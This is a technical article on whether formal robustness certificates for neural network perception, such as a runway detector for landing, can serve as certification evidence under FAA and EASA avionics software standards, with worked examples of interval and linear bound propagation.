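# Formal robustness certificates as certification evidence for neural network perception in avionics

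## Aircraft approval and neural network perception: the background

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated set around one image. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve airborne software on evidence that it meets written requirements and does nothing else. A neural network that interprets camera images learns its behaviour from example images, and nobody writes requirements for the individual numbers inside it. Avionics engineers therefore need other evidence, and robustness certificates are one candidate.

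### A camera that finds the runway

Runway detection is a convenient example because the task is narrow and researchers have published data for it. As an airliner comes in to land, a forward camera takes pictures and a neural network locates the runway in each one. *LARD* (2023), which describes a public set of runway images, reports that the current equipment for landing in bad weather is expensive to install and maintain and reduces the number of landings per hour. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance, and a lone pilot, if airlines ever fly with one, might not manage every landing task.

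*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that dataset, splits the job into three stages. The first draws a box around the runway. The second marks the runway's four corners and some of its outline in the picture cropped to that box. The third computes the aircraft's position and orientation from those points, which requires ordinary geometry but no learning.

They also state where the system has to work. Engineers call this the operational design domain (ODD): the stated conditions in which the network must do its job, such as distance, light, weather and runway type. For the runway finder it looks like this:

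| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the threshold (the start of the landing surface) | 6,000 m to 280 m |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 3° either way |
| Descent path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll | up to 30° either way at first, 15° from 4,500 m, 10° from 2,500 m |
| Yaw relative to the runway | up to 24° either way, 18.5° from 2,500 m |
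| Runway | painted threshold stripes, at one of 260 busy airports |
| Weather | clear |

Bougacha and colleagues kept to clear weather (the last row) for research convenience, partly because some of their image sources cannot simulate night or bad weather. An airline would want the ODD to include haze, rain and darkness, and evidence from clear daylight would not apply to those conditions.

Distance alone makes the task harder in some images than in others. The images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a sample scenario in the paper has a 60° field of view. With that geometry, a runway 45 m wide, a common width at large airports, spans about 7 pixels at 6,000 m and about 140 at 280 m. A two-pixel error hardly matters at 280 m, but at 6,000 m it is almost a third of the runway's width.

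### From severity to probability and rigour

Approval starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which the applicant, usually the manufacturer, examines each function of the aeroplane and asks what would follow if it failed. The applicant then assigns each failure condition to one of five classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, ties each class to a probability. The class also determines the assurance level (DAL or IDAL), which runs from A to E and sets how rigorously an item must be developed. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes how the software levels correspond to the classes.

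| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency | Average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in crew workload | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
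| Minor | Slight loss of margin | Probable | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement | E |

The FAA treats these figures as aids to judgement, so a calculation that meets one is not conclusive. The rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition. European rules are largely the same.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives a rationale for the figure of 10⁻⁹. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions per aircraft. For none of them to occur in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

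The runway finder's place in the table depends on how the aircraft uses its output. If the box only appears on a display in front of two pilots who can see the runway, a wrong box might count as minor. If the autopilot steers by the computed position down to low altitude, with nothing to check it, the same wrong box could be catastrophic. The kind of error also matters. Rushby notes that a function that misbehaves is often more dangerous than one that stops. Here, a crew that gets no runway position can abandon the approach, but may follow a false position that looks plausible.

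The applicant also cannot average the risk over hours of cruise with the camera idle, because the FAA applies the target per flight when a failure matters only in one phase of flight. The camera works for about 80 seconds, from 6,000 m to 280 m at 70 m/s.

Hardware meets such targets through duplication. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (2021) puts realistic hardware failure rates at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, four orders of magnitude short of the target for catastrophic failures, so designers install independent channels instead of looking for a single part that meets the target. Duplication does not protect against design mistakes. Two computers that run the same network on the same image make the same error, and the FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

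For errors of design the FAA accepts development assurance: planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Engineers can test a simple device in every state it has, but they cannot do so for a complex function, so they rely on a disciplined process whose rigour grows with the severity of a failure. Four industry standards describe that process, each with a European twin:

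- **ARP4754B (ED-79B)** governs the development of the aircraft and its systems.
- **ARP4761A (ED-135)** governs the safety assessment, from the hazard list to the probability calculations.
- **DO-178C (ED-12C)** governs airborne software.
- **DO-254 (ED-80)** governs airborne electronic hardware.

Aircraft approval guidance changes slowly. DO-178C dates from December 2011, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), as does its supplement on formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include robustness certificates. The newest addition, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), offers recommendations on applying ARP4754B and has no regulatory force.

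### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

DO-178C states that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Level A in the table therefore does not mean that the software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, and the safety assessment cannot use a failure rate for software as it does for a pump.

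Their own argument against such numbers is that software does not corrode or wear out. They imagine a program with a 16-bit counter that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps to zero. Its perfect record until then would have been no evidence that the next run would succeed. Ladkin and Littlewood, whom they dispute, answer that nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive, so failures are random from the user's side and statistics apply. That seems right in principle, but it helps little at the strictest safety levels. For its strictest class, with dangerous failures at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, the industrial standard IEC 61508 requires 4.6 billion hours of failure-free operation at 99% confidence, which would take one computer about 525,000 years.

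The targets concern how rarely a function fails, while the software levels only demand increasing evidence of correctness. Rushby calls it a conundrum why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. He favours an answer due to Littlewood and others, that more scrutiny raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A program that meets its written requirements is correct, but it is perfect only if those requirements are also right. A robustness certificate is evidence of correctness, since it shows that a network has a specified property, but it does not provide a failure rate.

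### What the network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The usual function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. A layer with input x, weights W and constants b outputs ReLU(Wx + b), which becomes the next layer's input. The last layer commonly omits the ReLU.

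Two pixels and two units are enough to see it work. Let p and q be the brightness, from 0 to 255, on either side of a possible runway edge, and let the network compute

h₁ = ReLU(p − q), h₂ = ReLU(q − p), score = h₁ + h₂ − 2.

A positive score means "edge". With p = 130 and q = 125, h₁ is 5, h₂ is 0 and the score is 3, so the network reports an edge. The ReLU lets the network respond to contrast in either direction, which no single weighted sum can do. Without it, the two differences would cancel and the score would be −2 for every picture.

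In a real network, a training program sets the weights. It runs the network on labelled images, here pictures with the correct box attached, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times. Bougacha and colleagues provide about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources and reserve half of the airports for testing, so no test runway appears in training.

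Test results of this kind fall short as evidence of a failure rate, though they look like one. If a network made no errors on 55,000 test images, that would support, at 99% confidence, an error rate below roughly 1 in 12,000 images. This bound would hold only if the images were independent samples of what the camera will capture in service, which simulator images are not.

The network's weights stay fixed once the aircraft is in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that European and US regulators both take this position. EASA's guidance separates offline training from the static model used in flight, and the FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems and limits its first approvals to learned ones. A network that kept learning in service would no longer be the one the authority had examined. Any proof about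 it would also lapse, since a robustness certificate holds for one particular set of weights.

### Three kinds of output

What a proof must show depends on the network's output. A classifier gives one score per label, such as "runway" and "no runway", and the label with the highest score is its output, so an error is a wrong label. An object detector gives a box for each object it finds, usually as four numbers with a label and a confidence score. It can miss a runway, detect one that isn't there, or put the box in the wrong place, and at an airport with parallel runways it has several to detect. A pose estimator gives the camera's position and orientation as six numbers, and its errors are measured in metres and degrees.

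The first stage of the runway finder is a detector. The natural property to prove for a classifier is that the winning label does not change. A detector also needs a tolerance, such as a limit on how far the edges of the bounding box may move, and somebody has to derive that limit from how much error the later stages and the aircraft can tolerate.

### A small change and a proof against it

Darkening the first of the two earlier pixels from 130 to 128 and brightening the second from 125 to 127 changes each by two grey levels, less than 1% of the brightness range. No pilot would see a difference between the two pictures, but the score drops from 3 to −1 and the edge is no longer detected.

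Larger images make this worse. A single weighted sum over a 1,024 by 1,024 image with three colour values per pixel has about 3.1 million inputs. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and each input shifts by one grey level in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by about 3,100. If the shifts go up and down at random, as in ordinary sensor noise, the sum typically changes by about 1.8. Real networks are more complicated than one sum, but a developer can likewise test them with random noise for a long time and never come near the worst case.

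A certificate addresses the worst case directly. If each pixel in the two-pixel network can change by up to one grey level, the difference between them cannot fall below 3, so the score cannot fall below 1, and the network reports an edge for every picture in that set, including untested ones. The claim is false if each pixel can change by up to two grey levels, as the example above showed. For networks of realistic size, a program has to compute the limits layer by layer, but the result is still that a property of the output holds for one image under every change in a permitted set.

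Bezzecchi and colleagues list sensitivity to input perturbation among the characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to address, and resilience to small perturbations among EASA's concerns. It is harder to establish whether a robustness certificate counts as evidence in an approval, and what it would be evidence for. Changes of up to one grey level in one image are a tiny part of an ODD that runs from 6,000 m to 280 m at 260 airports. The changes that occur in flight, such as glare or a dirty lens, may not resemble those covered by the proof, and the software on the aircraft may not compute exactly what the analysed network does.

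## What the airborne software standards accept as evidence

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, divides development into steps, and an applicant must show that the output of each step agrees with that of the step before. A robustness certificate counts as evidence only if it shows something that one of these steps requires.

### From a requirement to a running program

The chain starts with system requirements, which the aircraft's designers give to the software team. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes the remaining steps. The team writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. From these it develops an architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. A programmer then writes source code, and a compiler turns it into executable object code for the aircraft's computer.

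The last stage of the runway finder, which computes the aircraft's position from the runway's corners, is ordinary software and fits this chain well. For example, with the camera geometry given earlier, a runway 45 m wide that spans w pixels is about 39,915/w metres away.

- High-level requirement: the software shall output the distance to the runway, and shall mark it invalid if the image is old or the runway spans fewer than 5 pixels.
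- Low-level requirement: if w is at least 5 and the image is fresh, set d to 39,915/w and valid to true; otherwise set valid to false.

The source code is then short:

```
valid = false;
if (w >= 5 && fresh) {
    d = 39915.0 / w;
    valid = true;
}
```

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), every system requirement at level A must trace through the software requirements to source code and test cases, and the code must trace back to the requirements. A reviewer who wants to know why the number 5 is in the code can trace it to a low-level requirement and then to a high-level one. DO-178C also requires the developer to show that there is no extraneous code, meaning code without a corresponding requirement.

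Joyce (2011) explains in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that verification in this standard means checking the output of a step against its input. Checking that the system requirements are the right ones is validation, which the standard does not cover. Developers verify requirements, design and source code mostly by review and analysis, and executable code mostly by test. Every test comes from a requirement. According to Chen's description of coverage analysis under DO-178C, each requirement needs tests of both normal operation and robustness. A normal test of the distance code might use a new image and w = 100, with an expected answer of 399 m. A robustness test might use w = 0.

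The developer then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. This is structural coverage analysis. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, give its purpose as finding weak test cases, inadequate requirements and extraneous code. There are three measures:

- **Statement coverage** means that every statement runs at least once. The single test with w = 100 and a fresh image achieves it here.
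- **Decision coverage** means that every decision also comes out both true and false. That takes a second test, say w = 3 with a fresh image.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** means that each condition inside a decision changes the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, w = 100 with an old image, to show that freshness matters.

| Level | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage |
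|---|---|---|
| A | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | High-level | None |
| E | None | None |

### The runway network in the same chain

The first stage of the runway finder is a network that draws a box around the runway. A developer can write a high-level requirement for it, such as "for every image within the ODD, each edge of the box shall lie within 3 pixels of the runway's true edge". Anyone can check that on a labelled image. But the requirement is about runways and weather, and the network receives 3.1 million brightness values. Nobody can define "an image of a runway" in terms of those values, which is why developers train a network to find it.

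The low-level requirements pose a greater problem. For a single unit, a developer could write "multiply these 27 inputs by these 27 weights, add 0.12 and apply the ReLU". A programmer could code from that and a tester could check it, but nobody could explain why the seventh weight is 0.031 and not 0.029, because no requirement led to either number. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write that people cannot interpret the weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation.

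*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) works through the level C objectives one by one for a network that reads airport signs during taxiing. It treats the trained network as both the low-level requirements and the architecture, and tests the network on images instead of checking the low-level requirements against the high-level ones. This gives the developer a way to address the objectives on low-level requirements. However, because the same set of numbers serves as both the low-level requirement and its implementation, comparing code with requirement can reveal errors in copying the weights but can't show whether the weights themselves are bad.

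Tracing every line of the source code would not show a reviewer how the network recognizes runways either. The code is a short program that loops over layers, multiplying and adding, and reads the weights as data.

Structural coverage most clearly fails as evidence for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can produce 100% coverage. Suppose the code for the two-pixel edge detector from the previous section sends both units through one ReLU routine, "if z is below 0, set z to 0". A picture with brightness 130 and 125 gives z = 5 in one unit and z = −5 in the other, so a single run executes every statement and takes both branches of the decision. The decision has only one condition, so the same picture also satisfies MC/DC. That one test gives the score computation the structural coverage that level A requires,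 but the detector still misses the edge at 128 and 127.

*Runway Sign Classifier* leaves statement coverage out of its scope on the grounds that such metrics are unrepresentative for a network. Level C requires statement coverage, so an applicant who omitted it would need the certification authority to accept something in its place. The problem mostly disappears at level D, which requires neither tests of low-level requirements nor structural coverage.

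SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and published in Europe as ER-022, compares the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the usual way of developing machine learning, and outlines what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues find that this report and an earlier industry report, AFE 87, both raise concerns about gaps in requirements, traceability and coverage. They also list the difficulty of detecting unintended behaviour in rare conditions or on data unlike the training images, and the differences between the computers that train a network and those that run it in flight. They say both reports conclude that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. DO-178C therefore remains in force for everything around the network, and the follow-up standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to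 provide what the traditional methods lack.

### Two meanings of robustness

Avionics engineers and machine-learning researchers use the word robustness for different properties. DO-178C, as quoted by Moy and Ledinot, defines it as the extent to which software can "continue to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions". For the runway finder, abnormal inputs include a black frame from a dead sensor, a frozen frame, and a frame with half its rows missing. The correct response is usually to report that no valid position is available, and a requirement has to specify that response.

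In machine learning, a network is robust if small changes to its input do not substantially change its output. The original input is typically an ordinary image from within the ODD, and the changes may be as small as one or two grey levels per pixel. Under DO-178C, both the original and the altered image are normal inputs, so a proof about them belongs with the normal-range tests, even if it is called a robustness proof.

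Either property can exist without the other. A network that draws the same box in the middle of every image is perfectly stable, but it also draws that box on a black frame. A program that reliably rejects black and frozen frames may still fail to detect the runway when each pixel shifts by two grey levels.

The same mathematics still applies, however, if the engineer chooses a different set of inputs. With a dead sensor, for example, both pixels of the edge detector might lie between 0 and 2. In every such frame, their difference is at most 2, so the score is at most 0 and the detector reports no edge. This proof covers abnormal inputs, so it is evidence of robustness as DO-178C defines it.

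Dassault-Aviation has applied the same idea to conventional software. From 2004 its engineers experimented with formal verification of the flight control software of Falcon business jets, in units of roughly 50,000 lines of code. Moy and Ledinot report that the engineers widened the input intervals to represent abnormal conditions, then used a tool to propagate those intervals through the code and check a few hundred assertions. This proved about 85% of the assertions, and theorem provers handled the rest. Most assertions were intervals, such as the permitted range of an argument to a library function. The analysis took about a person-month to set up, then saved about a person-month on each later software release. The saving was in manual analysis, because Dassault had never tested these properties. These figures come from the company's own engineers.

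As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, EASA's guidance uses "robustness" to cover behaviour both under small perturbations and in adverse or off-nominal situations. An applicant who submits a robustness proof therefore has to state which inputs it covers.

### DO-333 and the use of proof in place of tests

DO-178B, the 1992 edition, mentioned formal methods only as an "alternate method", and applicants had to persuade the authority to accept them in each case. Joyce notes that Airbus received credit for formal methods on the A380, apparently with some difficulty. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, provides written guidance for what had been negotiated case by case. It allows formal methods to address a few objectives in part or to be the main evidence for many. A company that uses proofs only to find bugs, without claiming credit for them, does not need the supplement.

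DO-333 defines a formal method as a formal model combined with a formal analysis, and a model is formal if its notation has a precise mathematical meaning. It recognises three families of analysis:

- **Deductive methods**, such as theorem proving, derive a property from the program by logical steps.
- **Model checking** explores every state that a model can reach.
- **Abstract interpretation** replaces exact values with a simpler description, such as an interval, that is certain to contain them.

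Interval and linear bound propagation are forms of abstract interpretation. A trained network with fixed weights is an exact mathematical function, so it can serve as the formal model under the definition.

*DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller, applies one method from each family to a dual-channel flight guidance system. NASA commissioned the work because it expected applicants to need guidance beyond the supplement. The case studies are meant to illustrate the evidence that each method produces for DO-178C's verification objectives, and they do not attempt a complete certification.

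Airbus has used proofs in real approvals. According to Souyris and colleagues, since 2002 it has used unit proof in place of unit tests, which check a single function against its low-level requirements. Moy and Ledinot name the A380, A350 and A400M military transport as aircraft with software verified this way. An engineer writes the low-level requirements as a contract in logic. The precondition states what the function may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true of its outputs. Another engineer writes the function in C, and a proof tool called Caveat checks the code against the contract.

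In the distance code, one clause of the postcondition could be "if valid is true, d is at most 7,983 m". The tool works backwards through the code and derives that w must be at least 5 before the division for d to be at most 7,983 after it. The program reaches the division only if w is at least 5, so the clause holds for every possible w and the program can never divide by zero. A unit test would have tried only a few values, perhaps 4, 5 and 6.

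Even with proof, Airbus still tested how the functions worked together, because it wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language. It also tested timing and hardware behaviour. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could rerun the proofs after each change. Again the companies are judging their own work, but Airbus moved the technique from research into the teams that write its avionics software, which suggests the saving was real.

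### Five conditions for credit

The supplement and its users' experience give five conditions a proof must meet before it can replace a test. A runway certificate can meet some more easily than others.

The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property may be false. Joyce, quoting the draft supplement, applies this requirement to the underlying logic, the software tool, any axioms the user adds and any assumptions about the subject. Interval bound propagation satisfies it in principle, because the bounds it computes may be too wide but never too narrow. Searching for harmful changes to an image does not satisfy it, because failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The analysis tool must also be qualified under DO-330 where necessary.

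**The requirement is correctly formalised.** The draft calls for review or analysis to show that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the informal one, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a controller that switches power on and off in response to three inputs. If an engineer leaves one input out of the model, the model may imply that the power stays off even though the missing input can turn it on. A proof based on that model would be mathematically valid but would not apply to the real controller.

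The same can happen to the runway finder. Suppose the informal requirement is that sensor noise must not move the box by more than 3 pixels, and the formal version covers only changes of up to 2 levels in each brightness value. If the camera's noise sometimes reaches 4 levels, the network can meet the formal requirement and still violate the informal one. Moy and Ledinot remark that errors in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements, and that formal methods cannot ensure that engineers have captured the system's safety needs correctly.

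**The assumptions are justified.** A proof holds only if its assumptions do, whereas a test on the aircraft's computer runs under real conditions. Moy and Ledinot give the range of values from a sensor as a typical assumption, and they want every assumption to be known, understood and justified. The camera's data format guarantees that brightness stays between 0 and 255. A limit on noise has to be supported by measurements across the temperatures and light levels that the camera will encounter. The hardest assumption to support is that pictures taken in flight resemble those used to compute the certificates.

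**Coverage is shown where proof replaces tests.** Structural coverage measures tests, so DO-333 substitutes four activities, which Moy and Ledinot describe:

| Activity | What the developer shows | Unit proof at Airbus | The runway network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Each requirement has complete evidence | The tool proves each property for all inputs | Possible for each certificate |
| Complete | The requirements specify every output for every input condition | Proof, then manual review of the contracts | Certificates specify outputs only near chosen images |
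| Dataflow | No output depends on an input it should not use | The tool compares the code with the design | Every pixel is a permitted input, so a network that relies on a nearby road would pass |
| Extraneous | No code lacks a requirement | Manual review for unreachable code | No reviewer can tell which weights are surplus |

The second activity is strict enough that the low-level requirement for the distance code would fail it, because the requirement gives no value for d when the image is old, and the program then keeps the previous distance. A reviewer can find that gap in a function with two inputs. For a network that takes images, certificates around 55,000 test pictures would leave the output unspecified for every image outside the certified regions.

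According to Joyce, the drafting group concluded that a developer could practically establish coverage for a component by formal methods or by tests, but not by a combination. If any testing supports the claim that the executable code complies with its requirements, the developer must measure structural coverage in the usual way. This would apply to a developer who proves stability around some runway pictures and tests accuracy on others. A single picture might then complete the structural coverage without showing whether the proofs and tests together were enough.

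**The proved properties hold for the executable code.** A unit test runs the compiled program, so it can catch compiler errors that a proof about source code would miss. Airbus therefore analysed the compiler's output and the effect of its settings to check that the compiled code kept the properties proved on the source. Souyris and colleagues describe two stronger options: a compiler that its developers have proved correct once and for all, and a separate program that checks each compiled file against its source. A neural network adds a step, because engineers usually analyse the model as saved by the training software, but the aircraft runs a converted version.

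### Whether there is a requirement to formalise

An engineer might object that the five conditions are irrelevant. Formal analysis compares a program with a requirement, but a trained network gets its behaviour from example images. If nobody can state mathematically which images show a runway, an analysis under DO-333 has no requirement to compare the network with.

How far this is true depends on the inputs. Cofer (2023) presents an analysis of a neural network for collision avoidance, in which engineers could write requirements about how the two aircraft fly and how far apart they are. Marabou, a tool that checks properties of neural networks, confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. It also found that, at the minimum distance, the aircraft failed to turn away from an incoming intruder. Each requirement covered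 a whole region of inputs, and the engineers could write it without examining the network's weights. Pixel values have no such regions, because no range of brightness corresponds to "runway ahead, 3,000 m".

What a developer can write for images is a requirement about the neighbourhood of one picture. Let x be a picture whose correct box has its edges at b₁ to b₄, and let fₖ(x′) be the position that the network gives for edge k in picture x′. The requirement is:

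for every x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, |fₖ(x′) − bₖ| ≤ t for each edge k.

This requirement has the same form as the contracts that Airbus proves, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. It is unambiguous, and analysis can verify it. Because it refers to the correct box, it also rules out a network that is consistently wrong around x. The requirement could plausibly derive from EASA's guidance, which includes objectives on the stability of trained models. In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could address those objectives.

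Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes another source of contracts. Prophecy, a NASA research tool, examines a trained network, infers regions of input that seem to lead to a particular output, and then proves that they do. The resulting contract is true of the network, but it is derived from what the network does. If the network mistakes some taxiways for runways, Prophecy could infer and prove a contract that describes this error, so an engineer still has to compare each contract with the intended function. Brat also points out that many requirements on a machine-learning component are probabilistic, such as "Find at least 99.9% of runways", and NASA's tool for writing formal requirements could not yet express those. Such a requirement also cannot be expressed as a set of neighbourhood requirements.

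The objection therefore applies to finding the runway but not to stability near given pictures. A certificate of stability could still receive credit, because DO-333 lets a formal method address an objective in part. DO-178C also provides for derived requirements, which do not follow directly from the level above and which the developer must pass to the safety assessment. The choice of ε, t and the pictures would fit this category. Safety engineers would then have to decide which hazard, if any, becomes less likely when the box stays within t pixels near those pictures.

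## How interval and linear bounds prove an output property

A requirement about the neighbourhood of one picture covers far too many pictures to test individually. If each of the 3.1 million values in the runway image can stay the same or change by one grey level up or down, the number of possible pictures has about 1.5 million digits. A verifier, a program that checks such requirements, instead computes a limit that the output cannot cross for any picture in the set and compares that limit with the requirement.

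### The formal statement

Let x be an image and S(x) the set of images that the certificate covers, for example all images in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε. Let f_c be the network's score for the correct label c, and f_j its score for a rival label j. The margin over that rival is

m_j(x′) = f_c(x′) − f_j(x′).

A robustness certificate is a proof that the margin m_j(x′) is positive for every x′ in S(x) and every rival j, which means that the classifier gives the correct label throughout the set.

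Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write the same condition as a minimisation: find the smallest margin anywhere in S(x) and check that it is above zero. The verifier does not need the exact minimum, only a positive lower bound, which is a number guaranteed to be at or below the minimum. Most of the work in this field goes into raising that bound.

The runway detector outputs a box, and each edge k must satisfy |fₖ(x′) − bₖ| ≤ t. This is equivalent to t − fₖ(x′) + bₖ ≥ 0 and t + fₖ(x′) − bₖ ≥ 0, so the four edges give eight quantities that must be nonnegative. Like the margin, each is a weighted sum of outputs plus a constant, so the same methods work for both.

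*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) classes such a requirement as a local property because its precondition refers to one sample image. The choice of S(x) depends on the camera and weather. The calculations below need only the lowest and highest value for each input.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts from the limits on the inputs and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

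μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. The reason for removing them is that a weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at the top of its range and every input with a negative weight at the bottom. In both cases the input adds its radius times the size of its weight. The sum therefore lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

The ReLU is easier to bound because its output never falls when its input rises. An input between l and u therefore gives an output between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

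A network with two inputs is small enough to work through in full. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, each within e of 0.5, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − 0.2,

where y is the margin of the correct label over its only rival. In the original picture both pixels are 0.5, the three units give 1, 0.5 and 0, and the margin is 0.3.

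Now let e be 0.1, so each pixel may lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum inside h₃ has weights 1 and −1, so its centre is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and its radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The same rule gives the other rows.

| Unit | Sum before the ReLU | Range of the sum | Range after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h₃ | x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |

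The lower bound on y uses the lowest value of h₁ and the highest values of the other two, which gives 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.3. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the margin is positive for every picture. It also doesn't show that some picture has a negative margin, and in this example none does.

The bound of −0.3 is loose because it combines values from two different pictures. Both h₁ and h₂ depend on the same sum. For h₁ to be 0.8, both pixels must be 0.4, which makes h₂ 0.3. For h₂ to be 0.7, both pixels must be 0.6. In every picture h₁ − h₂ is exactly 0.5, but subtracting the intervals gives a minimum of 0.1, because separate intervals don't record how the two units vary together. This difference of 0.4 accounts for the entire gap between −0.3 and the true minimum of y, which is 0.1.

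The same thing happens if a verifier bounds two scores separately and then subtracts. Suppose the correct label's score is 2h₁ − h₃ and the rival's is h₁ + h₂ + 0.2. The margin is still y, but the correct label's score is at least 1.4 and the rival's is at most 2.1, which gives a lower bound of −0.7. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last layer before computing any bounds, which restores the bound of −0.3 here. The losses between earlier layers remain. They acknowledge that interval bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks, and they address this with certified training, which adapts the weights to make the bounds tight.

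### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

Linear bound propagation keeps more information. For each unit it stores formulas in terms of the previous layer's outputs, as well as a lowest and a highest value. Weighted sums are linear already, so they need no approximation. A ReLU whose input z lies between l and u falls into one of three cases:

- If l ≥ 0, the unit is always active and ReLU(z) = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always inactive and ReLU(z) = 0.
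- If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and no single line describes it.

For an unstable unit the verifier uses one line above the ReLU and one below:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. The ReLU is convex, so the line lies on or above it between those points. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin, and the verifier can pick any α between 0 and 1. The line never rises above the ReLU, since αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

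In the example, h₁ and h₂ are always active and only h₃ is unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. Its upper line is 0.2(z + 0.2)/0.4, or 0.5z + 0.1. This line is exact at both ends of the range, and its error is largest at z = 0, where it gives 0.1 and the unit outputs 0.

### Substituting back to the pixels

CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses these lines to turn the whole network into one linear formula. It works backwards from the output:

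1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. For a lower bound on the margin, a unit with a positive weight takes its lower line. A unit with a negative weight takes its upper line, since subtracting more makes the result smaller.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the pixels remain, then find the lowest value of the formula over S(x).

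In the example h₁ and h₂ become their own sums, and h₃, which has a negative weight, takes its upper line:

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − [0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1] − 0.2
= 0.2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The two copies of x₁ + x₂ cancel when the terms are collected. The interval bounds don't capture this cancellation because they bound h₁ and h₂ separately.

The last step is to find the formula's minimum over the box. Because the formula is linear, this minimum is its value at the original picture minus e times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which is 0.2 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1. The bound is positive, so the network gives every picture in the set the correct label. The bound is also exact, because at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4 the units output 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and the margin is 0.1.

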